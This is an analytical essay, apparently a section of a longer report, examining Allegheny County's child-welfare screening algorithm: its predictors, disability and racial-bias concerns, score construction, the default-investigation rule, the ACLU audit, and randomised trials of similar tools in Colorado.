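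Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, made the best-known objection to the data in her book *Automating Inequality* (2018). She argued that the county's records mostly describe people who depend on public services. Families who can pay for their own therapy, drug treatment and childcare appear in few of these records, so the tool has less data that could raise their risk scores, even if they have the same troubles.

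V1's predictors largely support her objection. Public benefits account for 16 of the 68 published variables in the placement model, and neighbourhood poverty accounts for two more. The developers removed the benefits from V2 because the source data had changed and no longer matched, not because of this objection. V2 still used the poverty rate of the ZIP code and whether Medicaid had paid for the child's birth. It also had a predictor for parents with no behavioural health history, a group that would presumably include parents who had seen a private psychiatrist for years.

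The objection is strongest when two reported families have similar problems but different incomes. It is weaker for families nobody reports, because they get no score. The weights haven't been published, so a benefit record could in principle lower a score, for example if food stamps help a family meet its basic needs.

The county replied on 31 January 2018 that Eubanks's account had "numerous inaccuracies". It gave a broader defence to two Associated Press journalists, telling them that its disability-related data "is predictive of the outcomes" (Ho and Burke, 2023, *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare*). This doesn't answer Eubanks, because records of poverty would also predict removal if caseworkers were quicker to remove poor children. A better reply is that screeners could already see these records, so they would still have them when making decisions even if the model left them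 out.

Ho and Burke's *Not magic*, published about six weeks later, found that the developers had excluded criminal history and ZIP codes from a tool for Los Angeles County after community concerns about racial bias, but used both in Pittsburgh.

Some predictors also never expire. V2 counts whether a parent was ever on juvenile probation, so probation at 15 can add to a score at 40. *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023), from the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), quotes an audit that HRDAG worked on with the American Civil Liberties Union. The audit concluded that such predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on families.

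### Disability and the Justice Department

Citing three anonymous sources, Ho and Burke reported in January 2023 that lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had been examining the tool, after several people filed complaints in the autumn of 2022. The complaints raised the possibility that the tool discriminated against families with disabilities, whom the Americans with Disabilities Act protects. The department declined to comment.

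The developers' lists of predictors show why someone might worry about the tool's use of disability and mental health data. V1's placement model had four predictors based on SSI and one that counted services for neurotic disorders, and its re-referral model had one for depression. V2 dropped SSI and the other benefits predictors, along with every predictor tied to a particular diagnosis. Of the behavioural health predictors, it kept only three, which mark people with no behavioural health history. In 2023 the county still defended using SSI data, arguing that children with disabilities are more likely to suffer abuse or neglect and that parents with disabilities may need more support.

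Traci LaLiberte, who studies disability and child welfare at the University of Minnesota, told the reporters that there is no evidence that parents with disabilities harm their children at higher rates. Her statement doesn't contradict the county's claim about children, but that claim doesn't support V1's use of SSI payments to the alleged perpetrator. LaLiberte's main objection was that a diagnosis is not behaviour. The county's remark about support would be a good argument for offering help, but the score influences whether the county investigates a family.

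*Not magic* describes the case of Lauren and Andrew Hackney, who have developmental disabilities. During a formula shortage, their baby refused her bottles and became dehydrated. They took her to hospital, and the county placed her in foster care, where she remained more than a year later. Their lawyer filed a federal complaint in October 2022, and the family expected to speak to Justice Department lawyers in March 2023. The county wouldn't disclose any score. The case is weak evidence about the tool's influence, because a report about a dehydrated baby in hospital might well have led to an investigation at any score.

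No outcome of the inquiry has been made public. *The Number That Knocks*, an unsigned newsletter article (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), described the inquiry in July 2026 as still open and without public findings. This is weak evidence that anyone is still working on it, and its status in October 2026 is unclear.

The Hackneys also sued the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors in 2024, alleging a conspiracy to end their parental rights because of their disabilities. By April 2026, a federal judge had let the suit go ahead, according to WPXI's *Federal judge clears family’s federal lawsuit against Allegheny County CYF*. The suit is separate from the federal inquiry and mainly concerns how staff treated the parents.

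### The ethical review

Before the launch, Allegheny County asked Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, of the University of California, Berkeley, to review the tool's ethics. The county calls the review independent, but both reviewers belonged to the consortium that had won the contract to build the tool. The county's Department of Human Services published their analysis with its reply in March 2017.

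Dare and Gambrill conceded that meaningful consent was difficult and perhaps impossible, because the county had collected the data for other purposes and people who need a service can't really refuse to give the information it asks for. They justified using the data anyway on the grounds that the tool scores a family only after somebody has raised a concern about a child, which gives the county some reason to look further. They also argued that if staff were already entitled to see the records, the tool was just a better way of doing something permitted, though only so far as a diligent screener could have found the same information.

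They also recommended rules for using data about relatives and other adults who weren't the main concern of the call. DHS replied that neither consent nor the use of other people's records was a relevant concern, because it already owned the data, the tool opened no new records, and only staff who could see the records would see the score. DHS proposed no rules for relatives' data in its reply.

DHS had a sound argument about access to the records, but a model uses them differently from a screener. A screener who reads a grandmother's file can decide that it has nothing to do with the complaint, while a model gives the file its usual weight whether or not it is relevant. The reviewers' argument about the call also applies only to scoring families. The developers built the model with de-identified records of children from old referrals, and no new concern about those children justified using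 them.

In discussing race, Dare and Gambrill compared the tool with predictive policing. They argued that when police search young Black men because of earlier searches, the only result is more searches, whereas a high score from the tool leads to a visit that can correct a mistaken score and bring help. That is partly true, but the visit can also end in a child's removal, and any case the investigator opens becomes a predictor. The reviewers also noted research by the developers in which compulsory field screens made screeners more inclined to close referrals about Black children. DHS relaxed its rule on field screens at the launch, but said it would use optional ones more.

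Dare and Gambrill approved the tool, subject to staff training, monitoring and adequate funding. Much of their argument about consent depended on the county scoring a family only after a call had given it a reason to look, and they contrasted this with scoring every child at birth. According to Ho and Burke, by 2023 the county had built another algorithm focused on newborns.

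## Turning probabilities into a score from 1 to 20

The placement model estimates a separate probability of removal for every child in a referral, but the call screener never sees them. The software ranks each probability against those from old referrals, converts the rank to a score from 1 to 20, keeps only the highest score in the household, and displays either that number or a label. The model's weights don't determine any of these steps, so the developers and the county could have done each differently. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services noted considerable debate over how to present the scores in 2017, but it said little about the options it rejected.

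### Ranking the children and cutting the ranks into groups

The developers set the scale by sorting the probabilities of children in referrals from 2010 to 2014 and dividing the list into twenty groups of equal size. A newly referred child scores 20 if their probability would have been in the top 5% of that list, 19 if in the next 5%, and so on down to 1.

The score is therefore a rank, and it doesn't show how much the children's probabilities differ. In this invented example, the cutoff between scores 5 and 6 is a probability of 2.3%, between 18 and 19 it is 26%, and between 19 and 20 it is 40%.

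| Child | Estimated chance of placement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2% | 5 |
| B | 2.4% | 6 |
| C | 27% | 19 |
| D | 38% | 19 |
| E | 41% | 20 |
| F | 85% | 20 |

Children A and B have almost the same risk but different scores. Child F's risk is twice child E's, but both score 20.

The real scale is uneven in the same way. For the 2017 report, the developers divided 23,069 test records into four groups by placement score. From lowest to highest, the groups contained 24%, 44%, 25% and 7% of the children. Within two years, 2% of children in the lowest group had gone into placement, 6% in the next, 16% in the third and 36% in the highest. The middles of the two lowest groups are about seven steps apart on the 20-point scale, and their placement rates differ by four percentage points. The middles of the two highest groups are about three steps apart, and their rates differ by 20 percentage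 points. So a step near the top raised the placement rate by roughly ten times as much as a step near the bottom.

There was no strong reason to choose twenty groups. The ACLU's 2023 audit of the tool, *The Devil is in the Details*, quotes a 2018 paper that calls the choice "not a principled decision". Vaithianathan, who led the tool's development, co-wrote that paper.

The number of groups limits where the county can set a cut-off. With twenty groups, it can move a cut-off such as 18 only in steps of 5% of children. With ten, it would have had to choose between the top 10% and the top 20%. Displaying the probability itself would have allowed any cut-off and shown screeners that most children with middling scores stay at home.

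The twenty groups are equal in size only in the data that set the scale. When the ACLU scored each child in the test records individually, every score covered roughly 5% of the children, but staff had screened in all of those children. Vaithianathan and colleagues describe the comparison group as all the children in the referrals, which would include those whom staff had screened out. If only screened-in children set the scale, a score of 10 means average risk among children whom the county investigated, and fewer than 15% of all referred children would score 18 or more.

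The sizes can also change over time. If families reported in 2021 had longer county records than families reported in 2012, more of their children would score 20, because the software still compared them with the earlier group.

### The highest score in the household

Keeping only the highest score discards the other children's scores, the number of children, and which child the score belongs to.

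The ACLU gives the example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. The maltreatment report is about the five-year-old. Under the county's policy, the screener sees a high-risk label for the whole family instead of that child's score of 5 or all three scores, which would show that the risk was concentrated in the teenager.

Using the maximum also produces odd differences between families. A family whose three children all score 17 gets a 17, while a family with scores of 1, 1 and 18 can get the high-risk label. The label requires a child under about 16 in the referral, but that child doesn't have to be the one with the high score. A 17-year-old who scores 18 can trigger the label for a household with a four-year-old who scores 3.

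Larger families also have more chances to produce a high score. Suppose that 15% of children score 18 or more, as the equal groups imply, and that siblings' scores are unrelated. The chance that at least one of $n$ children scores 18 or more is

$$P_n = 1-(1-0.15)^n = 1-0.85^n$$

| Children in the household | Chance if siblings' scores are unrelated | Chance if siblings always score the same |
|---|---|---|
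| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 28% | 15% |
| 3 | 39% | 15% |
| 5 | 56% | 15% |

The true chance lies between the two columns. Siblings usually share parents, an address and the adult the caller accused, so many of their predictors are identical, but they differ in age, birth records and their own histories with the county. If 60% of the siblings of high-scoring children also scored 18 or more, the chance for a two-child household would be 15% + 15% − (60% × 15%), or 21%.

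Vaithianathan and colleagues report that under V2, 24% of referrals had a child who scored 18 or more and a child young enough for the high-risk rule. In the sample that Rittenhouse and colleagues used, the average screened-in GPS referral involved 2.4 children. If every referral had that many children and their scores were unrelated, about 32% of referrals would have had a high score. The comparison is approximate because the sample covers different years and household sizes vary. But 24% is well below 32% and well above 15%, as expected if siblings' scores are similar but not identical.

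For the same reason, a family with a displayed score of 20 is not necessarily in the top 5% of families. On the same assumptions, as many as 12% of referrals could include a child who scores 20.

V1 inflated the displayed numbers further by showing the screener the higher of the placement and re-referral scores. A referral with two children had four scores, and if these were unrelated, the chance of at least one being 18 or more would be 48%. Showing the higher score affected the number on the screen but not the default to investigate.

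There are good reasons to use the maximum. An investigator visits the whole household, and an average could be low even when one child is in serious danger, if the siblings are safe. Before the tool existed, county staff already had to assess every child in a referral. But this doesn't explain why the developers left the scale unchanged after taking the maximum. They could have ranked each household's highest score against those of other households, so that scores of 18 to 20 went to 15% of referrals instead of 24%.

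With the cut-off still at 18, that change would have removed the default to investigate from about 9% of referrals, or roughly 1,000 a year at the 2017 volume of GPS referrals. Fewer decisions than that would have changed, because staff investigated many of these families before the tool existed. The county could also have cancelled most of the effect by lowering the cut-off to 16, so the influence of the household maximum depends heavily on whether the county would have done so.

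### What appears on the screen

Screeners rate a referral for risk and safety before running the tool, so they have already formed a view when the result appears. In V1 they saw a number and one of four classes: low, medium, high or mandatory screen-in.

The developers redesigned the screen for V2. It shows the score on a horizontal bar that runs from green at 1 to red at 20, but only for referrals that fall under neither the high-risk nor the low-risk protocol. The developers expected screeners to see a score for 72% of referrals, only a high-risk label for 24%, and only a low-risk label for 4%. The bar spaces the scores evenly, although the underlying probabilities are far from evenly spaced.

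The high-risk label doesn't show whether a child scored 18 or 20, although a step on the scale matters most in that range. This may stop staff from treating an 18 as borderline, but a supervisor considering an override can't tell from the label whether a child only just reached the cut-off or is among those with the highest estimated risk.

The discarded information still exists. According to the 2017 report, the county's software keeps a history of every run, including the variables for each person. DHS could therefore show screeners all the children's scores without changing the model.

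In its April 2024 review of research on the tool, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) said it planned to change how it presents scores so that staff would understand risk better. One possibility was to show separate scores for different outcomes instead of a single number. That would restore some of the information V1 lost by merging two outcomes, but it would not show which child had the high score.

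### The ACLU audit

The ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group tested how much several of these choices mattered. DHS gave them de-identified records on referrals from 2010 to 2014. The records covered nearly the same children as the developers had used for V2 and included about 800 variables. DHS also supplied the weights for several versions of the model and three months of live data from early 2021. Most of the audit concerns the model running in July 2021, which the auditors call V2.1. The developers built it the same way as V2, but its weights were slightly different.

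The auditors first changed how the tool turns children's scores into a result for a family. When each child had an individual score, Black and non-Black children were spread similarly across the scale, except at 1 and 20. Giving each household one score raised scores for everyone, but more for Black households, and the gap was especially large at 20. Under the county's protocols, 33% of Black households would have been labeled high-risk, compared with 20% of non-Black households.

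These rates are consistent with the developers' figures. If about half of the households were Black, roughly 26% of all households would have had the label, close to the 24% expected for V2. Like the county, the auditors counted a household as Black if the records listed at least one person on the referral as Black. Larger households are more likely to meet that definition and to include a high-scoring child. But household size does not fully explain the difference in rates, because Black households also had higher scores on average than non-Black households of the same size.

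A gap in labels doesn't by itself show that the labels are wrong. In their 2019 report, the developers calculated how much more often children went into placement if their referral met the high-risk protocol. The ratio was 3.1 for Black children and 3.2 for non-Black children. A smaller share of the labelled non-Black children went into placement, a sign that the model scored them slightly too high compared with Black children. These results are a reasonable defence if removals are a fair measure of risk. The auditors reject that premise because they think the child welfare system removes Black children too readily.

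The developers mostly measured accuracy by comparing each child's score with what happened to that child, although a screener sees one result for the whole household. The ACLU tried six combinations of scores and outcomes. It used each child's score, the alleged victim's score, the household maximum or the protocol label, and it counted removals either for each child or for any child in the household.

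The tool often looked best when the auditors measured it as the developers had. When they used the household maximum or the protocol label instead, it sometimes ranked families less accurately, wrongly flagged more of them and showed larger racial differences. The auditors also tested how well the tool ranked children of different races against each other, and the results were worse for Black people in all six combinations. The developers' published accuracy therefore describes the model's scores for children better than it describes what screeners use.

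### Records that families cannot outgrow

The auditors also measured the effect of the predictors that never expire. The table shows how often people in a referral had such records.

| Permanent record | Black households | Non-Black households |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| County jail | 65% | 40% |
| Public benefits | 97% | 80% |

V2 had dropped V1's public benefit records, so the last row matters mainly for other versions of the tool.

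The auditors refitted the model without any of these permanent predictors, and its AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737, which means it would put about two fewer pairs of children in the right order out of every 1,000. Dropping all juvenile probation data instead also gave an AUC of 0.737. Among families with a juvenile probation record, the share labeled high-risk then fell by more than 10%.

Removing the permanent predictors had a much smaller effect on the racial gap. In referrals with five or more individual records, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of non-Black ones, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Without the permanent predictors, the gap was 15.6 points. The better argument for dropping these predictors is that they burden individual families for life and add almost nothing to accuracy.

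The audit found similar results for behavioural health records. It identified several pairs of people whose predictors were identical except that one person's alleged perpetrator had a behavioural health record. That person scored up to three points higher, enough to turn a 15 into an 18. Refitting the model without any behavioural health data lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

Dropping a predictor can do harm even if the AUC barely changes. The AUC averages over all pairs of children, while the county acts mainly on children with scores near the top. Two models with the same AUC can give the high-risk label to different families, and some of the children who lose the label might later be placed outside their homes. The county would need to count those children both to know how much harm a fairer model would do and to justify keeping the predictors.

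### The county's response and the limits of the audit

Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues, who audited the tool, asked the county for comment on 23 January and 22 February 2023 and had received no reply when their paper came out. In a plain summary of the audit, they wrote that the tool's designers hadn't replied either. DHS did not cite the audit in its 2024 research review.

The county has defended its disability-related data as predictive but said it had sometimes removed such data when updating the tool, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023). The audit's refitted models suggest that behavioural health data helped prediction very little, at least in V2.1.

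In the 2024 review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services argued that the tool was reducing racial disparities, citing studies that compared actual decisions before and after its launch. Those studies are compatible with the audit, because the tool could label more Black households high risk and still narrow the gap in investigations if staff without the tool had treated Black and White families even more differently.

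The audit couldn't measure that effect because its main results are simulations. The auditors applied a 2021 model to referrals from before August 2014, so screeners never saw those scores and supervisors never overrode them. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledged this when they wrote that the county's method "could have" produced inequitable outcomes. Their position also matters when interpreting the results, since the ACLU campaigns on civil liberties and the paper ends by questioning whether agencies should use tools like this at all. But the auditors gave the exact model version and the rules they applied, and DHS has the data needed to check their results.

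The county had switched to V3 by the time the paper appeared. The auditors had V3's weights but not the data behind it, so the gap between 33% and 20% may not hold for the current model. Using the highest score of any child in the household almost certainly still matters, because Rittenhouse and colleagues report that screeners still see only that score.

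## The rule that defaults high scores to investigation

Under the high-risk protocol, called "mandatory screen-in" in V1, the county investigates any household that scores 18 or more unless somebody decides against it.

### What the rule does

The rule applies when at least one child scores 18, 19 or 20 and the household includes a child below an age limit. In April 2024, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services gave the limit as younger than 16. Rittenhouse and colleagues give it as 16 or under in their text and as under 16 in a note to a figure. "Under 16" is probably right because the county's account agrees with the note. The difference affects only families whose youngest child is exactly 16.

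When a referral meets both conditions, the software hides the numeric score, shows a high-risk label and sets the decision to screen-in. To close the referral, staff need a supervisor's explicit approval. A supervisor already makes the final decision on every GPS referral, so the rule only changes what happens when nobody objects and makes objecting more work. Under V1, the county also documented and reviewed each decision to override the default, according to its 2019 FAQ.

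Staff need a supervisor's approval to close a referral that defaults to investigation. The later low-risk protocol makes closing some referrals the default, but staff can investigate those families without a supervisor's approval.

The rule can't apply to a family without a score. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (DHS) decided to score a referral only if its Data Warehouse held more than demographic details about at least one person involved. DHS estimated that about 10% of referrals had no score as of April 2017. Under V1, staff investigated 23% of the unscored referrals, a lower rate than for any scored group. Many of these families probably had few problems, but a family that had just moved to the county would also be exempt from the default, even if it had a serious history elsewhere.

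### Who chose 18, and why

DHS says its leadership drove the policies on using the tool, with input from frontline staff and its own data analysis. The cut-off was therefore a management decision, and nothing in the model makes 18 a better choice than 17 or 19.

The department's 2019 FAQ gives one reason for the V1 threshold, which was to capture as many as possible of the children at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injuries from abuse. That aim alone can't determine a cut-off, because investigating every referral by default would capture all of these children. Somebody must have weighed the children captured against the number of extra investigations, but the FAQ doesn't explain how.

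The evidence on deaths and near-deaths was also thin, because the developers had found only 21 such children. If, for example, 15 of the 21 had scored 18 or more, the capture rate would have been 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 86%. Moving the cut-off by one point might have added or removed a child or two, which is too few to show whether 17 or 18 was the better choice.

Because a score is only a rank, the cut-off fixed the share of referrals in the default group much more firmly than the level of danger. In the developers' figures, the group held 24% of referrals under both V1 and V2, although the two models were quite different. At the 2017 volume, 24% is about 2,800 GPS referrals a year. The county could instead have set the cut-off at a probability of removal, such as 25%, so that the group grew or shrank with the estimated risk of the families reported.

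Supervisors could override the rule from the start, so "default" has always described it more accurately than "mandatory", a word the department put in quotation marks in its FAQ for this reason. Under V1, supervisors closed 39% of the referrals the rule covered. By contrast, the county investigates all CPS referrals. The larger change came with V2, when staff stopped seeing the score itself for referrals covered by the rule.

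### How to measure what the rule adds

Simple comparisons give contradictory estimates of the rule's effect. Under V1, staff investigated 61% of referrals in the mandatory group and 47% of those in the next group down, which suggests the rule added 14 percentage points. But before the tool existed, staff investigated about 75% of the children whom the model would have put in the top group, which suggests the rate fell by 14 points.

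Neither comparison is sound. Families in the top group had longer records and more serious histories, so staff would have investigated more of them even without the rule. The older figure counts children instead of referrals and probably includes CPS referrals, which staff had to investigate.

A randomised trial would have settled the question, but DHS decided against one, mainly for practical reasons. The next best method is a regression discontinuity, which compares families just below a cut-off with families just above it. The two groups have almost identical estimated risks, so they should be alike on average. If the rule applies to only one group, a sudden difference in what happens to them at the cut-off is probably due to the rule.

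The method works best with the model's underlying probabilities because each score covers a range of them. A family at the bottom of the range for 17 may have a clearly lower risk than one at the top of the range for 18. In the invented example below, each column covers 1,000 children whose probabilities are very close to the cut-off.

| | Just below | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 1,000 | 1,000 |
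| Children investigated | 500 | 620 |
| Children with an injury visit in the next two months | 60 | 57 |

The rule causes 120 more investigations and there are three fewer injuries. If the rule affects injuries only by causing investigations, each extra investigation prevents 3/120, or 0.025, injuries. Written generally, with $p$ for the household's highest estimated probability, $c$ for the cut-off, $D$ for whether the county investigates and $Y$ for the outcome, the effect of an investigation is

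$$\tau=\frac{\lim_{p\downarrow c}E[Y\mid p]-\lim_{p\uparrow c}E[Y\mid p]}{\lim_{p\downarrow c}E[D\mid p]-\lim_{p\uparrow c}E[D\mid p]}$$

The top line is the jump in the outcome at the cut-off, and the bottom line is the jump in the investigation rate. The result applies only to families whose investigation depended on the rule. In the example, staff would have investigated 500 of the 1,000 children and left 380 alone with or without the rule, so the estimate doesn't measure the effect of investigating those 880.

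Two conditions have to hold. The first is that nobody can move particular families across the threshold. Screeners can't edit a score, but they add people to a referral, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services noted in its 2024 research review that some staff had rerun the tool with slightly different data to learn how it behaved. If staff did this until a family they trusted fell below 18, the two groups would no longer be alike. The software records every run, so researchers could avoid the problem by using the first score.

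The second condition is that crossing the cut-off affects the child only through the investigation. This is plausible in Allegheny County because investigators never see the score, so they have no reason to treat a family just above the cut-off differently from one just below.

Even a perfect comparison of families just above and below the cut-off can't separate the effects of the rule's parts, because they all begin at the same score. Below the cut-off, a screener might see a score of 17 near the red end of a bar. Above it, the screener sees a high-risk label and no number, and the software has already selected screen-in. A jump in investigations could come from the alarming label, the default, or the extra work of getting a supervisor to approve a closure. To separate these effects, the county would have to show some staff the label without the default, or keep the default and show the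 number.

### What happened to families just above the cut-off

Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey (2025) used this method in *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* to study how investigations affect families. Children just above the threshold for a default investigation had fewer injuries and more preventive care in the two months after the referral than children just below it. The effects were consistent across children's sex, race and age. Investigations also made it more likely that a parent would be jailed. After examining several possible explanations, they concluded that the investigation itself, rather than removal from home or a parent's arrest, improved children's health.

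The discontinuity study is a working paper, and Rittenhouse also wrote the 2026 evaluation of the tool with two of its developers. But the study's design is much stronger than a comparison of high-scoring families with everyone else. It gives evidence that sending somebody to the home helps, at least for a while, whereas the 2020 hospital study could show only that high-scoring children get hurt more often.

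State law gives investigators 60 days, so the two-month window covers little more than the investigation itself. Parents may be more careful while a caseworker is visiting and return to old habits later. Investigators can also ask for a medical check, which may explain part of the increase in preventive care. In *Better Together?*, a trial of a similar tool in Colorado, Grimon and Mills left out the first 30 days after each referral for this reason.

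The drop in injuries could also mean that parents under investigation avoided the emergency department after minor injuries, because doctors have to report suspected abuse. The rise in preventive care suggests that families weren't avoiding doctors altogether, but a parent could take a child to a check-up that the caseworker expects and still not bring the child in with a bruise. Effects that lasted for a year, or a fall in injuries too serious to leave untreated, would be more convincing.

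High scores were more weakly linked to later injuries among Black children, possibly because some of them scored high for reasons unrelated to danger. If so, investigating them should have done less good. Investigation was found to have similar effects on Black and White children near the cut-off, which is some evidence against this explanation for children scoring near it, although a difference between subgroups is hard to detect unless the sample is very large.

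Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey interpret the effect on jailing as a sign that investigations uncover crime in the home. That may protect some children, but jailing is a heavy burden on families who would not have been visited if their estimated risk had been slightly lower. It can also affect later scores, because V2 counts county jail records.

The estimate applies to families scoring close to 18. The county can use it to help decide whether to move the cut-off a little, since families scoring 17 are probably much like those scoring 18. It can't show whether the default helps families scoring 20, most of whom staff might have investigated anyway, or whether the county should extend the default to families scoring 10.

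A comparison at the cut-off also leaves out families whom the county stopped investigating. The overall investigation rate barely changed in the tool's first year. If the county can handle only so many investigations, sending a worker to a family that scores 18 may mean closing a referral about a family that scores 12, and the comparison would miss the second family's loss. The rule could therefore benefit children just above the cut-off and still do little for children overall.

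If the rule raised the investigation rate by 14 points throughout the default group, it changed the decision on roughly 3.4% of GPS referrals (14% of 24%), or close to 400 a year. The 14 points is the gap between the top two groups under V1 and probably overstates the rule's effect. Lowering the cut-off to 17 might bring another 7% of referrals under the default, if households kept the same mix of high and low scores. The same 14-point increase would then change about another 1% of decisions, or a little over 100 a year.

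### Larimer County: a score without a default

Colorado counties use tools that the Allegheny developers built, but without a rule like Allegheny's. Two research teams have studied these tools, each in a different county.

*Better Together?* reports the randomised trial that the county's 2024 review cites, under an earlier title, as Grimon and Mills (2022). The trial took place in a large Colorado county, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies as Larimer. Grimon and Mills are not on the development team, but Vaithianathan's research centre at Auckland University of Technology ran the tool and supplied the scores, and she and Putnam-Hornstein lead the research programme that includes the study.

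In Larimer County, teams of about five workers meet each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, a trial randomly assigned whether they could see each household's score. It covered 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. Households that were reported again kept their original assignment, so none switched groups.

The team heard the allegation read aloud, and then one member, usually the supervisor, looked up the score. The screen showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child, with the household's highest score displayed most prominently, and the estimated chance of removal. That chance was 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The team then discussed the case until everyone agreed. Nobody had to use the tool, but meeting notes show that workers recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one.

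The main outcome was an index of harm based on six kinds of hospital visit that researchers associate with maltreatment. Children in the group with the tool scored 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than those who didn't. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from 16.6 to 13.2 per 100 children.

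These results are promising but uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for injuries runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%, so chance could explain the drop (p = 0.068). Grimon and Mills had registered the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the way they combined them, although all six moved in the right direction. In 11% of the cases where workers should have had a score, a temporary fault kept them from seeing it. Those children did about as well as children in the control group, as one would expect if the scores themselves made the difference.

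Larimer workers did not achieve this by investigating high-scoring children more often. They investigated about 30% of referrals with or without the tool. In both groups the investigation rate barely varied with the score, so a child who scored 20 was about as likely to be investigated as a child who scored 3.

Grimon and Mills give good reasons why a useful score could still lead to this. State law and the current allegation largely decide whether a family qualifies for an investigation, and the tool doesn't use the current allegation. Many high-scoring children also had an open case or a recent visit, so another visit might have added little. In the year before the referral, the county had investigated 30% of the children with the highest scores.

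The tool seems to have changed which families the workers chose in other ways. When the teams had seen a score, the children whose referrals they closed went on to have less hospital-recorded harm, by 0.06 standard deviations, although this result too falls just short of the usual standard for significance. Among investigated children, investigators found an injury in about 11% of cases with the tool and 6% without it. With the tool, meeting notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. The benefits were almost entirely in complicated referrals, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

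The workers improved their choices without following the score, possibly because it summarised the family's history and freed the team to concentrate on what was new. Grimon and Mills can't rule out a simpler explanation, that seeing any number reminded workers to think about history.

The 2024 review also used the trial as evidence on race, reporting that the gap between Black and White children fell by 50% for investigations and 56% for injury hospitalisations. The February 2026 version of the paper gives less support for this. Only 170 of the children were Black, and some of the groups that Grimon and Mills compared had as few as 23 children. They also found that an earlier, highly significant result on gaps in harm came from an error in how the statistical software handled their test. The reductions in those gaps are still large, but they could be due to chance.

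### Douglas County: what workers said about the score

Douglas County, also in Colorado, began a year-long randomised trial of a similar tool in February 2019, according to the developers' page, *Douglas County Decision Aid* (Centre for Social Data Analytics). Researchers recorded the county's meetings at which teams decided whether to investigate. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 referrals. None of the four helped develop the tool.

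Workers found scores in the middle of the scale useless. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and said they didn't know what it meant. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores, but mostly when the scores agreed with what they already thought. They sometimes guessed the number before looking it up. When a score surprised them, they usually explained why they thought the tool was wrong.

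Some of the explanations were reasonable. A team closed a referral that scored 19 because the parents' substance abuse was in the past and the county had already investigated it. Another team closed a neglect referral with the same score because the child had food and soap and had made it home from school. In Allegheny County, both referrals would have defaulted to investigation if the households had a child under 16, and the teams would have needed a supervisor's approval to close them.

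Many workers also wrongly assumed that the tool used parents' criminal records, and some admitted that they hadn't read the training materials.

Eiermann and colleagues found two referrals in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team was about to close a report of physical abuse, saw a score of 16, and took another look at a child's cuts that might have come from scratching. In the other, a score of 20 made a worker uncomfortable about closing a report of sexual abuse, and the team passed the new concerns to colleagues who were already reviewing an earlier referral about the child. There were fewer than 207 opportunities for a score to change a decision, because only some of the teams had access to scores.

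The researchers also tested whether higher scores went with more investigations and found no significant association (coefficient −0.02, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). The sample is too small to prove much. Under the 95% confidence interval, the odds of investigation at a score of 20 could be anywhere from about a third to nearly twice the odds at a score of 10. The transcripts are stronger evidence, because they show workers looking at a score without changing their decision. The workers knew that researchers were recording them, though, which may have made them more eager to show independent judgment.

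The larger Douglas trial suggests a somewhat bigger effect. Eiermann and colleagues report that workers who could see the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals. Grimon and Mills note that the pandemic disrupted the trial, and that its design gave families who were reported again a growing chance of having a score that workers could see. The trial was therefore too weak to detect effects on children's later outcomes.

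### Information compared with a default

The table sets out how the arrangements differ.

| | Allegheny County | Larimer County | Douglas County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | a screener recommends, a supervisor decides | a team of about five, unanimously | a team, by consensus |
| When staff see the result | after rating the referral for risk and safety | before the team deliberates | after the team's first assessment |
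| What they see for a 19 | a high-risk label | a score for each child and the chance of removal | the score and the chance of removal |
| What happens if nobody objects | investigation | no preset decision | no preset decision |

The default sets which scores should lead to an investigation. Workers in Douglas County had to decide for themselves whether a 12 or a 16 was a reason to investigate, and they rarely did. They could have used the chance of removal on the same screen to agree on a threshold, but the transcripts show no team doing so. Workers in Larimer County, who also saw the probabilities, apparently discussed only the scores as well. Displaying the probabilities may therefore not be enough to fix Allegheny County's uneven 20-point scale.

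The Colorado results are consistent with the idea that information doesn't change decisions on high-scoring families but a default does. They can't prove it, because the counties differ in many other ways. Allegheny County staff investigated 44% of GPS referrals over 2010–2019, against about 30% of referrals in Larimer County, so they had more room to act on a high score. Even before the tool, Allegheny staff investigated high-scoring families far more often than low-scoring ones. The Allegheny model also uses jail and behavioural health records that the Colorado tools mostly lack. About half of Allegheny referrals involve a Black child, compared with about 4% of the children in the Larimer trial.

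When people see the score may matter too. The Larimer teams saw it before they began to deliberate, and their discussions changed. The Douglas teams were told to look at it only after reaching a first view, and they mostly defended that view. Allegheny screeners also rate the referral for risk and safety before they see the score, so a score without a default might have had as little effect there as it did in Douglas County.

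Grimon and Mills also simulated a mandatory threshold for investigation in Larimer County, which no family in the trial had faced. They concluded that workers using the tool at their own discretion probably prevented more harm and treated groups of children more fairly than they would have under a threshold. This result seems to conflict with the finding that default investigations helped children in Allegheny County.

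Both studies could be right. Allegheny supervisors can close a high-scoring referral when the allegation is trivial, so the default leads to an investigation only when nobody objects strongly enough to override it. A mandate without overrides would also bring in families whom supervisors had good reasons to leave alone. The Larimer estimate also has to account for the many high-scoring children there who had recently had an investigation. The two studies therefore give some support to a default that supervisors are willing to override, but little to a mandate.

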